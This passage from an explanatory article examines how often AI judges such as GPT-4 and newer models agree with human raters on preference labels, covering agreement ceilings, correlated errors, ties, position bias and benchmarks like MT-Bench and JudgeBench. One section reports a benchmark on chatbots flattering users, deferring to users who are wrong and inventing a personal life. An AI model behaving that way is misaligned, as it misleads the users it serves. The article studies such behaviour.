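If two people agree 70 percent of the time, each is right about 82 percent of the time. A labeller who was always right would agree with one of them only when that person was right, so the ceiling on its agreement rate is about 82 percent. The ceiling rises to about 89 percent if the two people agree 80 percent of the time, and falls to 77 percent if they agree 65 percent of the time. If the labeller is compared with the majority label of three people who are each right 82 percent of the time, the ceiling is about 91 percent.

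The same reasoning gives an estimate of the model's accuracy. Call that accuracy q, and call the model's agreement rate with one person g. If the model's mistakes are independent of the person's, then

g = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

and therefore

q = (g − 1 + p) / (2p − 1)

Suppose two people agree 70 percent of the time, which implies that each is 81.6 percent accurate, and the model agrees with one of them 75 percent of the time. The model's implied accuracy is (0.75 − 1 + 0.816) / 0.632, or about 90 percent. If the model also agreed with that person 70 percent of the time, its implied accuracy would equal the person's. An agreement rate above 82 percent would imply that the model's accuracy was above 100 percent, which would mean sampling error had distorted the figures or one of the assumptions was wrong.

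The formula for q is a version of the Rogan-Gladen correction (1978), which uses the results of an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the correction to estimate the share of correct answers when a fallible model marks them, treating human labels as the truth. In the formula above, the person is the imperfect test and the unknown is the share of pairs that the model gets right.

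### When the formulas fail

The formulas can be far off if labellers make the same mistakes. Resnick and colleagues imagine human labels that are right 90 percent of the time. A perfect labeller would agree with them 90 percent of the time. So would a labeller that copied every human mistake and made its own on another 10 percent of items, though it would be right only 80 percent of the time. The formula gives both an accuracy of 100 percent. In the earlier example, where g was 75 percent and p was 82 percent, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 57 to 93 percent if nothing is known about how the mistakes overlap. Resnick and colleagues consider it generally unsafe to assume that a model's mistakes are unrelated to people's. A shared preference for longer answers would be enough to make them related.

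Shared mistakes among people also raise the estimate of p. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) split the chance that two labellers are both wrong into a part that independence would produce and a part that comes from correlation. If both labellers have the same error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, this chance is e² + ρe(1 − e), and the agreement rate becomes

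a = 1 − 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ)

Gorbett and colleagues studied pairs of language models judging factual claims and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in their written verdicts. If two people's errors had the same correlation, 70 percent agreement would mean that each person was right about 72 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent if their errors were independent.

Raters may agree on something other than quality. SummEval is a set of 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers rated separately. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026), an open-weight Qwen model's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers were consistent with one another, at 0.62, but the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the model's did. A ceiling based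 on the crowdworkers' agreement would be high, and neither the model nor the experts would come near it. Part of the experts' agreement wasn't independent, since their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 in a second round, when they could see one another's earlier scores. This is only one dataset, but few others include ratings of the same items by two separate groups.

The formula can give the wrong accuracy when some pairs are harder than others, even if all mistakes are independent. Suppose everyone gets 40 percent of pairs right and can only guess on the other 60 percent. Two people agree on all of the easy pairs and half of the hard ones, so they agree on 70 percent of pairs. The formula gives each person an accuracy of 82 percent, but the true figure is 70. A model that was right on every pair would agree with a person 70 percent of the time, and so would a model that guessed on all the hard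 pairs. The formula gives both models an accuracy of 82 percent, although their true accuracies are 100 and 70 percent.

Difficulty seems to vary a great deal in practice. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 language models classify the texts that the three students had labelled, then compared each model with one student at a time. On the seven tasks with the more reliable human labels, the model and the student agreed about 89 percent of the time on average when the other two students agreed with each other, and 66 percent when those two disagreed. If every text were equally difficult and all mistakes were independent, the two rates should be about the same. Some of these texts had no single correct label under the instructions, so "difficulty" here includes ambiguity. Repeated votes on the same pair can help separate difficulty from careless labelling.

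When a pair has no right answer, p and q mean different things. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer one answer and 30 percent prefer the other, as a matter of taste. Two people agree 58 percent of the time, and the formula gives a p of 70 percent, which is now the share of people with the more common preference. p is still a ceiling, because no label can match more than 70 percent of people, but q measures only how often the model's label matches the majority preference. A model with a q of 100 percent would disagree with 30 percent of people on every such pair without making a mistake.

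### Sampling error

An agreement rate also depends on which pairs happen to be in the sample. For n independent pairs, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

With 500 pairs and an agreement rate of 70 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about plus or minus 4 points. With 80 pairs it is 10 points, and reducing it to 2 points requires about 2,000 pairs. If two models each have a rate near 70 percent on separate samples of 500 pairs, their rates need to differ by nearly 6 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

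The implied accuracy is less certain than the agreement rate, because the formula divides by 2p − 1 and p is itself an estimate. In the example with an implied accuracy of 90 percent, estimating the model's agreement rate from 500 pairs and the human-human rate from another 500 would leave a margin of about 7 points. The true figure could be from 82 to 97 percent, even if all the assumptions held.

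These margins are too narrow if many votes come from the same prompts. MT-Bench has about 3,000 human votes but only 80 questions, and a judge that misunderstands a question will probably get several pairs of answers to it wrong. With ten votes per question and a correlation of 0.1 between matches on the same question, the margin would be about 1.4 times as wide. SummEval has 16 summaries of each article, so Narayanan resampled whole articles instead of single summaries.

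## How often does GPT-4 agree with people on general chat?

On everyday chat prompts, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater about as often as two human raters agreed with each other. Its agreement rates in the best-known studies range from 64 to 87 percent, mainly because the researchers treated ties differently and compared different kinds of answers.

### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

The most familiar figures come from MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues collected answers to its 80 two-turn questions from six models. Three were commercial (Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and three were smaller, with 13 billion parameters (Alpaca, Vicuna and LLaMA, a base model with no chat training). They recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities, and paid them $20 to judge 20 questions. The raters read instructions much like GPT-4's, plus a request to use the tie button sparingly.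 They voted on the opening answers and then on the follow-ups. They could skip up to five questions, and they could look at a reference solution for some questions, such as those on mathematics and reasoning.

On the opening questions, GPT-4 matched a randomly chosen rater 66 percent of the time with ties included and 85 percent without. Two raters matched each other 63 percent of the time with ties and 81 percent without. On the follow-up questions, GPT-4's rates were the same but the raters' rose to 67 and 82 percent, so with ties included they agreed with each other slightly more often than with GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues point out that 85 percent is higher than 81, but the margin of error on that difference is about 4 points. It is probably wider because many votes concern the same question, so the data fit equal agreement almost as well.

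The vote counts show what kind of disagreements these were. Only 859 of the 1,343 first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and a rater had a winner on both sides, so the 85 percent describes fewer than two-thirds of them. Combining the counts with the agreement rates gives this approximate breakdown:

| Outcome on the opening questions | GPT-4 and a rater | Two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 54% | 54% |
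| Both a tie | 12% | 9% |
| A tie for one, a winner for the other | 24% | 24% |
| Opposite winners | 10% | 13% |

GPT-4 and the rater picked opposite winners in only about one comparison in ten. Much more often, one picked a winner and the other called a tie. Position bias probably accounts for some of those cases, since Zheng and colleagues record a tie when GPT-4's two verdicts conflict.

When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the voting page showed GPT-4's verdict and explanation and asked for a reaction. Raters called the verdict reasonable in 75 percent of these cases and wrong in the other 25 percent. The 75 percent consists of 34 percent in which they were willing to change their vote and 41 percent in which they kept it. Some of the raters willing to change had probably made a mistake. Others may have found the explanation persuasive because they saw no equally fluent case for their own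 choice. The paper doesn't say whether the agreement rates use votes from before or after these changes. If they use the later votes, they overstate how often GPT-4 and the raters agreed independently.

Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with the majority label. Its agreement rates hardly changed, at 67 percent with ties and 85 percent without. A single rater matched the majority more often, at 81 and 90 percent, but this is weak evidence that raters do better. Each pair had only about 1.6 votes on average, so the "majority" was often one or two people. The majority also seems to include the vote of the rater being compared, which would raise the rater's score but not GPT-4's.

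Chatbot Arena's votes came from a much less controlled setting, where unpaid visitors typed in whatever they liked and voted on their own conversations. Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 single-turn votes from 2,114 internet addresses. GPT-4 matched the visitor's vote 64 percent of the time with ties included and 87 percent with them excluded. These figures can't be compared with a rate of agreement between humans, because only one person voted on each conversation.

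The rates without ties don't separate good judges from poor ones well. Claude-v1, which had reversed most of its verdicts in the test for position bias, still matched Arena visitors 84 percent of the time once the researchers removed ties and conflicting verdicts. With ties included, its rate was 53 percent. Vicuna-13B, a small open model that the researchers trained on 20,000 Arena votes, matched other visitors 85.5 percent of the time without ties, only a little less than GPT-4, but 56.8 percent with them. Many Arena pairs set a strong model against a weak one, and picking the better answer in such a pair doesn't take much skill.

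### Crowdworkers, summaries and a disputed sample

In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues found much lower agreement. Their simulated labellers matched the majority label of three crowdworkers 65 percent of the time, and a fourth crowdworker matched it 66 percent of the time. The paper gives the 65 percent figure both for a single GPT-4 prompt and for the pool of 13 simulated labellers, only five of which used GPT-4. Two of those five were told to prefer long or short answers. The best single GPT-4 prompt reached 68 percent.

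Dubois and colleagues did not allow ties. Crowdworkers marked one answer as only "slightly better" in about 18 percent of pairs, but the researchers treated these labels like any others. Some pairs differed only in punctuation or a few small edits, so the forced choice would have been close to random. In the training data, both answers in each pair came from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 65 percent comes from those pairs or from another set.

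GPT-4's disagreement with the crowdworkers was partly systematic. Dubois and colleagues also compared the majority of four simulated labels with the majority of four crowdworkers' labels. For one of the best GPT-4 prompts, the two majorities still differed on 33 percent of pairs. Asking GPT-4 again helped little because it usually gave the same label.

A human study of summaries produced results closer to those from MT-Bench. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, had both GPT-4 and people compare summaries from differently trained models. GPT-4 typically agreed with people at least as often as people agreed with one another, though the rate varied with the methods compared. Only about 1 percent of the human judgments were ties, so these rates are more comparable to the MT-Bench rates without ties.

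*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller test at the Chinese company Baichuan AI, in which human annotators agreed with experts about 70 percent of the time and AI annotators about 64 percent. The appendix shows that the two figures come from different samples, so they don't show that GPT-4 did worse than people on the same task.

The 70 percent comes from 209 pairs of answers by the company's 13-billion-parameter model, on subjects including general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics. Trained in-house annotators and members of the public each marked the first answer as better, the same or worse. The two groups agreed on 70 percent of the pairs and gave opposite marks on 4.5 percent. Without the "same" marks, they agreed 77 percent of the time.

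GPT-4 was tested separately, on 85 examples that staff picked, focusing on cases where the two human groups had disagreed. Its labels matched the in-house annotators' on 64 percent of these and the public's on 44 percent. A label can't match both groups when they disagree, so choosing examples this way keeps both rates low. The rates are therefore a poor guide to GPT-4's agreement with people on ordinary prompts.

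The result suggests that GPT-4 sided with the trained in-house annotators more often than with the public on disputed pairs, but the evidence is weak. Yan and colleagues also report that the in-house annotators differed from both the public and GPT-4 in only 9 percent of cases. Taken literally, this means the two human groups agreed on more than 60 percent of the 85 examples, which doesn't fit a sample focused on their disagreements.

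This table collects the main rates. "Raters" means the people who supplied the human labels.

| Study | Answers compared | Raters | Ties | Model-human | Human-human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn | Six models, 80 questions | 58, mostly graduate students | Counted | 66% | 63% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | Same | Same | Dropped | 85% | 81% |
| MT-Bench, second turn | Six models, 80 follow-ups | Same | Counted | 66% | 67% |
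| MT-Bench, second turn | Same | Same | Dropped | 85% | 82% |
| Chatbot Arena | 3,000 votes on answers from nine models | Unpaid visitors | Counted | 64% | None |
| Chatbot Arena | Same | Same | Dropped | 87% | None |
| AlpacaFarm | Answers to single instructions | Crowdworkers, majority of three | Not allowed | 65% for the pool, 68% for the best GPT-4 prompt | 66% |
| Baichuan, human test | 209 pairs from one model | Trained staff and the public | Counted | None | 70% |
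| Baichuan, human test | Same | Same | Dropped | None | 77% |
| Baichuan, GPT-4 test | 85 examples, mostly disputed | Same | Counted | 64% with staff, 44% with the public | None |

### How 65 and 85 percent can both be right

Most of the gap between MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm probably comes from ties. The MT-Bench figure of 85 percent leaves out every pair on which GPT-4 or the rater saw no winner, while AlpacaFarm made its crowdworkers choose on such pairs. If GPT-4 and the MT-Bench raters had also been forced to choose, and had tossed a coin for each of those 484 comparisons, they would have agreed on half of them, and the overall rate would have fallen from 85 to 72 percent. The rate between two raters would likewise have fallen from 81 to 71 percent. Real raters would agree a little more often than this, because people who call a tie often lean slightly one way.

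Agreement also depends on which models are compared. The MT-Bench answers come from models ranging from a base model to GPT-4, and agreement excluding ties rose from 70 percent for the most evenly matched models to nearly 100 percent for the least. If half the pairs in a study had 70 percent agreement and the other half 98 percent, the overall rate would be 84 percent. With only the evenly matched half, it would be 70 percent, even with the same judge and raters. Developers often draw both answers from one model when they collect training labels, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to those labels.

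GPT-4's agreement also depends on who the raters are. On the opening questions of MT-Bench, it matched the votes of Zheng and colleagues 92 percent of the time when ties were excluded, compared with 85 percent for the recruited raters. The researchers wrote GPT-4's instructions, so they may have judged by the same standard. The 92 percent comes from only 201 votes, and agreement with the researchers was 88 percent on the follow-up questions.

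Using a majority label makes the gap between the studies look smaller than it is. In AlpacaFarm, the simulated labellers agreed 65 percent of the time with the majority choice of three people, which should be easier to match than one person's choice. If all the pairs were equally hard and the crowdworkers' mistakes were independent, a crowdworker who matched the majority of three others 66 percent of the time would be right about 74 percent of the time. Two crowdworkers would then agree on about 62 percent of pairs, and the simulated labellers would match a single crowdworker on about 61 percent.

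People also agree less with each other in the study where GPT-4 agrees less with them. Without ties, two MT-Bench raters agreed 81 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 62 percent for two crowdworkers, and GPT-4's rate was within a few points of the human one in both studies. This suggests that the gap between the studies comes mainly from the pairs, the raters and the rules about ties, since a change in GPT-4's reliability alone would not have affected how often people agreed with each other. A developer who reads "85 percent" or "65 percent" needs the human-human rate from the same study to interpret it.

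### What accuracy do the MT-Bench rates imply?

The formulas for implied accuracy turn the MT-Bench rates into an estimate of how often GPT-4 was right. An agreement rate of 81 percent between two raters implies that each was right with probability

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.81 − 1)) / 2 = 0.894

GPT-4 agreed with a rater 85 percent of the time, which gives

q = (0.85 − 1 + 0.894) / (2 × 0.894 − 1) = 0.94

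So GPT-4 would have been right on about 94 percent of pairs and a rater on about 89 percent. For the follow-up questions, the estimates are 94 and 90 percent. If these estimates hold, most of the disagreements without ties were the raters' mistakes.

The 94 percent is a rough estimate. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 90 to 98 percent, and reusing the same 80 questions widens it. The estimate also assumes that GPT-4 and the raters make mistakes independently. Without any assumption about how their mistakes overlap, if GPT-4 agrees with the raters 85 percent of the time and the raters are right 89 percent of the time, GPT-4's accuracy could be anywhere from 74 to 96 percent.

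Removing ties also favours GPT-4, because it drops the pairs on which GPT-4 gave conflicting verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. Each rater voted only once, so votes from unsure raters who picked a winner anyway stayed in the data. The 94 percent therefore covers only pairs on which GPT-4 chose the same winner both times. The 81 percent between raters comes from a different set of pairs, including some that GPT-4 would have called a tie.

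The formulas also assume that all pairs are equally hard and that one answer in each pair is better. The first assumption is false for MT-Bench, since agreement varied so much between pairs of models, and the second is probably false for its writing and role-play questions.

The same method gives a different result for AlpacaFarm. A perfect labeller would match the majority of three crowdworkers about 83 percent of the time. GPT-4 with its best prompt matched it 68 percent of the time, which implies an accuracy of about 77 percent, only slightly above the 74 percent for a crowdworker. GPT-4 can't have been both 94 and 77 percent accurate in general, so each implied accuracy applies only to a particular judge, set of pairs and group of raters.

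### Newer models on open-ended preferences

Newer models don't agree with people on chat much more often than GPT-4 did. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with people 83 percent of the time on MT-Bench, about the same as GPT-4 in 2023. This isn't surprising, because with raters who were right 89 percent of the time, even a perfect judge could agree with them no more than 89 percent of the time. Figures for more recent models come mostly from tasks narrower than general chat, where results are mixed.

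*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people and two recent models judge 150 pairs of research ideas written by AI systems. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict as a person 64 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 65 percent of the time, while two people agreed only 44 percent of the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol and a person picked opposite winners 10 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 and a person 7 percent, and two people 10 percent. The models' lead of about 20 points therefore comes almost entirely from ties, rather than from better predictions of which idea a person prefers. The lead is also uncertain, because the interval around the 44 percent runs from 30 to 58.

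Newer models also still show the position bias that affects the rate with ties. When the researchers in the same study swapped the order of the ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its verdict on at least 89 percent of comparisons for novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness. Claude Opus 4.8 kept its verdict on at least 80 percent for those criteria, but only 72 to 76 percent for significance and clarity.

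Agreement was higher in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), where human evaluators had to choose the better of two systems' answers to questions about health checkups. Claude Opus 5.5 matched them on 90 percent of questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 84 to 89 percent, GPT-6 Sol on 78 to 80 percent and Solar Pro 4 on 73 to 75 percent. The models still agreed with the evaluators less than the evaluators agreed with each other, and the researchers recommend using models alongside people.

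One of the two systems won about two-thirds of the evaluators' votes, so a judge that always picked it would have agreed with them 67 or 68 percent of the time. Solar Pro 4 did little better than that, and Claude Opus 5.5 did a good deal better. The models mostly scored each answer separately. On the 17 questions where GPT-6 Sol gave both answers the same total, the researchers asked it to choose one, and it agreed with the evaluators only 59 to 65 percent of the time.

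Some recent reports that models beat people depend on comparing the models with the majority human label. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), the models' scores agreed with the majority of the human annotators more often than pairs of annotators agreed with each other. The researchers warn that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. He et al., whose tests include Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, give a similar warning.

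The drug discovery study also shows that a judge can have a high overall agreement rate and still be biased. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall agreement, and the researchers chose it as their judge. On completeness, it differed from the human majority on seven of the 30 questions and gave the lower score every time. Random errors would probably have included some higher scores too.

### Written rules and matters of taste

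Models can agree with people more closely when both apply a specific written rule. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. It listed behaviours to avoid, such as inventing a personal life or flattering the user, and judges decided whether a reply broke one particular rule. Six people labelled 90 replies, with two people on each. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with a person 86.7 percent of the time (kappa 0.71), and two people agreed with each other 88.9 percent of the time (kappa 0.76).

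A second round gave a slightly less favourable result. The researchers took 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules, and again had two people label each one. The people agreed with each other on 86.7 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them on 82.2 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79.4 percent and GPT-5.4 on 71.7 percent. People agreed at a similar rate in both rounds, so the lower figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is a useful check on the first round.

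Agreement also varied from rule to rule:

| Rule against | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing personal information | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Expressing emotions | 85.0% | 92.5% |
| Deferring to a user who is wrong | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Flattering the user | 90.0% | 70.0% |

A claim to have a body or a childhood is easy to recognise, but to apply the rule on flattery, a judge has to decide how much praise the user's message deserved. People mostly agreed about that, and all three models fell at least 20 points short of them. Each model figure comes from only 40 comparisons, so differences of a few points between rules mean little, but the gap on flattery is large. The gap also matters for preference labels, because a judge that misses flattery could reward a chat model for it.

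Agreement was much lower on a question of taste. For *LLMAdBench*, people compared answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. They chose the version they preferred, or a tie, on six criteria, including how naturally it read and how trustworthy it felt. Eight leading models matched the human label only 44 to 50 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random guessing among the three options. The raw rates exaggerate the contrast with *EUDAIMONIA*, where the judges had only two options. On a scale where random guessing scores zero and perfect agreement scores one, the advertising results are about 0.16 to 0.25, still far below the kappa of 0.71 for the written rules.

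Seven of the eight models also favoured an advertisement at the end of the answer, whether or not it carried a "sponsored" label. People preferred the end for labelled advertisements and a late position within the answer for unlabelled ones. Combining the eight models by majority vote did not fix this. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, beat all eight after training on the human choices, with 51 percent on labelled advertisements and 56 percent on unlabelled ones. The leading models had therefore missed preferences that a smaller model could learn from examples. It is unclear how much better any judge could do, because the dataset's totals work out at one human judgment per question for each comparison, so there is no rate of agreement between people to compare with.

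## What happens to agreement on reasoning, mathematics and code?

In a 2023 comparison by Hugging Face and the data vendor Scale AI, GPT-4's ratings matched people's most closely on brainstorming and least closely on code. Taste can explain why raters disagree about a list of ideas, but not why they disagree about whether a program works. When a prompt has a correct answer, researchers can check whether GPT-4 or the person was wrong.

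### Ratings by type of task

The 327 prompts came from a test set called Self-Instruct and from discussions with data vendors. Four open chat models answered each prompt: Vicuna and Koala, with 13 billion parameters each, and OpenAssistant and Dolly, with 12 billion each. Comparing every model with every other gave six pairs per prompt, or 1,962 in all. Scale AI's annotators rated the pairs for helpfulness and truthfulness on an eight-point scale. GPT-4 used the same scale, and its instructions mentioned helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail.

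| Type of task | Correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 0.60 |
| Creative writing | 0.55 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 0.46 |
| Question answering | 0.44 |
| Summarisation | 0.40 |
| Writing code from a description | 0.33 |

These figures are correlations, not agreement rates. A correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a person rates five pairs 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and GPT-4 rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. GPT-4 is always two points lower, so the correlation is 1. But a rating of 4 or less favours the first answer, so the person picks the first answer twice and GPT-4 picks it four times. They agree on only three of the five pairs. A high correlation could easily hide disagreement like this in the experiment, because GPT-4's ratings clustered at 1.

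The reverse is possible too. If a person rates four pairs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and GPT-4 rates them 4, 3, 2 and 1, both pick the first answer every time, yet the correlation is −1.

With extra assumptions, a correlation r can be converted into an agreement rate. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve centred on the middle of the scale, the rate is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which gives 70 percent for brainstorming and 61 percent for code. If both raters use only 1 and 8, equally often, the rate is (1 + r)/2, which gives 80 percent for brainstorming and 67 percent for code. GPT-4's preference for the first answer violates both assumptions, so these rates are only rough estimates.

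The figure for code is also uncertain, since only 25 prompts involved code. They produced 150 pairs, and if those were all independent, the 95 percent interval around 0.33 would run from 0.18 to 0.47. But each prompt contributed six pairs, which are not independent of each other. With only 25 independent observations, the interval would run from −0.07 to 0.64, which includes the figure for brainstorming.

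The Hugging Face researchers thought the pattern showed that people are better at noticing inaccuracies. They didn't test this, and the correlation would be just as low if GPT-4 noticed the bugs and the annotators missed them. It would also be low if neither program worked, because the raters would then have little reason to prefer either answer. Pairs in which neither program worked were probably common with models of this size.

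GPT-4 and the annotators ranked the four models in the same order: Vicuna, Koala, OpenAssistant, Dolly. This is a weak test of agreement, because some of the models were far apart in quality, and a judge can make many mistakes on individual pairs and still get the order right. According to the ratings fitted to the annotators' choices, people would prefer Vicuna's answer to Dolly's about 87 percent of the time.

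### Mathematics that GPT-4 could solve but not mark

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4's marking on ten mathematics questions. They showed it answers by LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B in both orders, making 20 trials. GPT-4 failed a trial if it called an incorrect answer correct.

With the usual judging prompt, GPT-4 failed 14 of the 20 trials. It failed 6 when the researchers told it to solve the problem before comparing the answers. It failed 3 when it solved the problem in a separate request, without seeing either answer, and the researchers then added its solution to the judging prompt as a reference. Twenty trials are too few to show that adding the reference works better than telling GPT-4 to solve the problem first, but the drop from 14 failures is probably real.

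LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B were both poor at mathematics, so both answers to a question could be wrong. GPT-4 could then fail the trial without preferring the worse answer, so a failure rate of 70 percent doesn't mean that 70 percent of the preference labels would be wrong.

That happened in one of the paper's examples. Two assistants were asked for the total price of five science fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. One answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 first declared the second answer correct, then did the calculation. It got the three subtotals right ($100, $90 and $90) but wrote that they add up to $295. The correct total is $280, which GPT-4 found when the researchers gave it the problem without the two answers.

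GPT-4 generates text based on everything that precedes it. By the time it reached the sum, $295 was already in the prompt and GPT-4 had called it correct, which probably made $295 more likely than the correct answer.

Asking GPT-4 to solve the problem first doesn't always prevent this. Another question asked how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The answer is 19, the integers from −14 to 4. One assistant answered 19 without showing any work. The other derived the correct range but miscounted and answered 20. The researchers had told GPT-4 to solve the problem independently, but it repeated the second assistant's working almost word for word, including the miscount, and chose the wrong answer. On its own, GPT-4 had counted the integers correctly and answered 19. A reward model trained on this label would learn to prefer a wrong answer with working to a correct answer without it.

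A separate solution helps as a reference because GPT-4 writes it before any wrong answer is in the prompt. It can't help much with problems GPT-4 is unable to solve.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't expose mistakes like these either. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 86 percent of mathematics pairs, but it can make the same calculation error both times. Zheng and colleagues warn that judges are more confident on mathematics and code even though they are often wrong.

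### Instructions with a right and a wrong answer

Several research groups have since built sets of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively better. A judge's score on such a set measures accuracy rather than agreement with human raters, so human mistakes limit the score only if they got into the answer key.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs in which one answer does what the user asked and the other doesn't. Experts agreed with each other on 94 percent of the labels.

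The researchers took 100 of the pairs from existing preference data. They checked each pair by hand and edited or dropped any where neither answer was objectively better or the label was wrong. GPT-4 was right on 93.5 percent of these pairs with a plain prompt.

Some of them came from AlpacaFarm, where GPT-4 had matched the crowdworkers' majority label only 68 percent of the time, even with its best prompt. The two figures cover different selections of pairs, but the gap suggests that many of GPT-4's disagreements with the crowdworkers involved pairs without a clear winner or incorrect human labels.

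The other 319 pairs are meant to mislead the judge. For the largest group, the researchers found a second instruction that resembled the first but asked for something different. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger model or a person answered the second. If the user wanted houseplants that need little light, for instance, the judge might have to choose between a clumsy list of such plants and a polished guide to garden flowers. The researchers then ran ChatGPT-based judges on each candidate pair eight times and kept only the pairs for which those judges did not usually choose the right answer.

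GPT-4's accuracy on the misleading pairs was 73.1 percent. It rose to 80.8 percent when the prompt included general rules, such as checking first whether the answer carries out the instruction. The best result was 82.8 percent, with the same rules plus a list of criteria and a reference answer that GPT-4 had written beforehand. With the rules in the prompt, asking GPT-4 to reason before its verdict lowered its accuracy from 80.8 to 76.6 percent.

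These results also show that GPT-4's verdicts can be much more consistent than accurate. On the 134 pairs built from similar instructions, GPT-4 with the plain prompt gave the same verdict in both orders 89.6 percent of the time but was right only 64.2 percent of the time, so it picked the wrong answer in both orders on 41 pairs, or 31 percent. Under the usual procedure, a developer would have accepted all 41 as reliable labels. With the most consistent prompt, at 99.3 percent, GPT-4 was still wrong on about a fifth of these pairs.

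### Choosing between a correct and an incorrect solution

For reasoning, mathematics and code, the closest equivalent is *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took difficult questions with known answers from existing tests, including university-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times. When only some of its answers were correct, the researchers paired a correct one with an incorrect one, which produced 350 pairs.

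GPT-4o wrote both answers, so a judge can't rely on differences in writing style between models. Tan and colleagues also removed answers that an automatic checker had marked wrong only because of their format. They tested GPT-4o as a judge, but not the original GPT-4.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44% | 48% | 66% | 62% | 51% |
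| GPT-4o, writes its own answer first | 51% | 54% | 75% | 60% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, same prompt | 62% | 66% | 66% | 64% | 64% |
| o1-preview, same prompt | 66% | 80% | 86% | 86% | 75% |
| o3-mini at high effort, same prompt | 68% | 90% | 88% | 100% | 81% |

GPT-4o's 51 percent is better than guessing, although Tan and colleagues describe it as no better. They showed each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as wrong, so a judge that tossed a coin each time would be right in both orders on only 25 percent of pairs. Even so, GPT-4o's labels would have been wrong or unusable on about half of the pairs.

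The last two models in the table are OpenAI reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. Verdicts improved with more reasoning effort, as o3-mini scored 71 percent at low effort, 77 percent at medium and 81 percent at high. The gain over GPT-4o was largest on code and reasoning and smallest on mathematics, where GPT-4o already had its highest score.

Tan and colleagues also asked four of the judges to solve the problems themselves. GPT-4o solved 55 percent and judged 57 percent of the pairs correctly, roughly what we would expect if it judged by solving the problem and choosing the answer that matched its own. It would then choose correctly whenever it solved the problem, but its wrong results would often match the wrong answer in the pair, which also came from GPT-4o. If its wrong results never matched and it had to guess in those cases, its score could reach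 77 percent.

Code didn't fit this pattern. GPT-4o solved 74 percent of the programming problems but judged only 60 percent of the pairs correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 88 percent as a solver to 64 percent as a judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 64 to 26 percent. Two correct programs can look quite different, so a judge has to find the bug by reading the code instead of comparing each answer with its own. In mathematics, where a judge can compare final results, all four models did better as judges than as solvers. There were only 42 programming problems and 56 in mathematics, so the individual figures are imprecise, but within each subject the difference went in the same direction for all four models.

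This may also explain the low correlation on code in the Hugging Face comparison. GPT-4 had to assess programs it couldn't run and give its rating before any explanation. The annotators may have had the same difficulty, though, so we can't tell from this whether they or GPT-4 made more mistakes.

A judge's score also depends on which model wrote the answers. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64 to 45 percent. GPT-4o scored 54 percent on the new set, so part of the drop must come from Claude being especially poor at spotting its own mistakes. A developer who has a model label its own answers would face the same problem.

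### What newer judges score

The best judges of 2025 did well on a harder format, used in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). It usually gives the judge one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 percent. Most of its 1,865 prompts come from real conversations with chat models. One mathematics prompt asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27, 73 and 80 degrees. The correct answer is acute scalene, and the three wrong answers all call the triangle obtuse.

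Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer to 89.8 percent of the mathematics prompts, and Claude Opus 4 to 74.9 percent. To compare this with accuracy on pairs, one can extend the Bradley-Terry formula to four answers. If the right answer's score exceeds each wrong answer's by d, then

P(right answer chosen from four) = 1 / (1 + 3 exp(−d))

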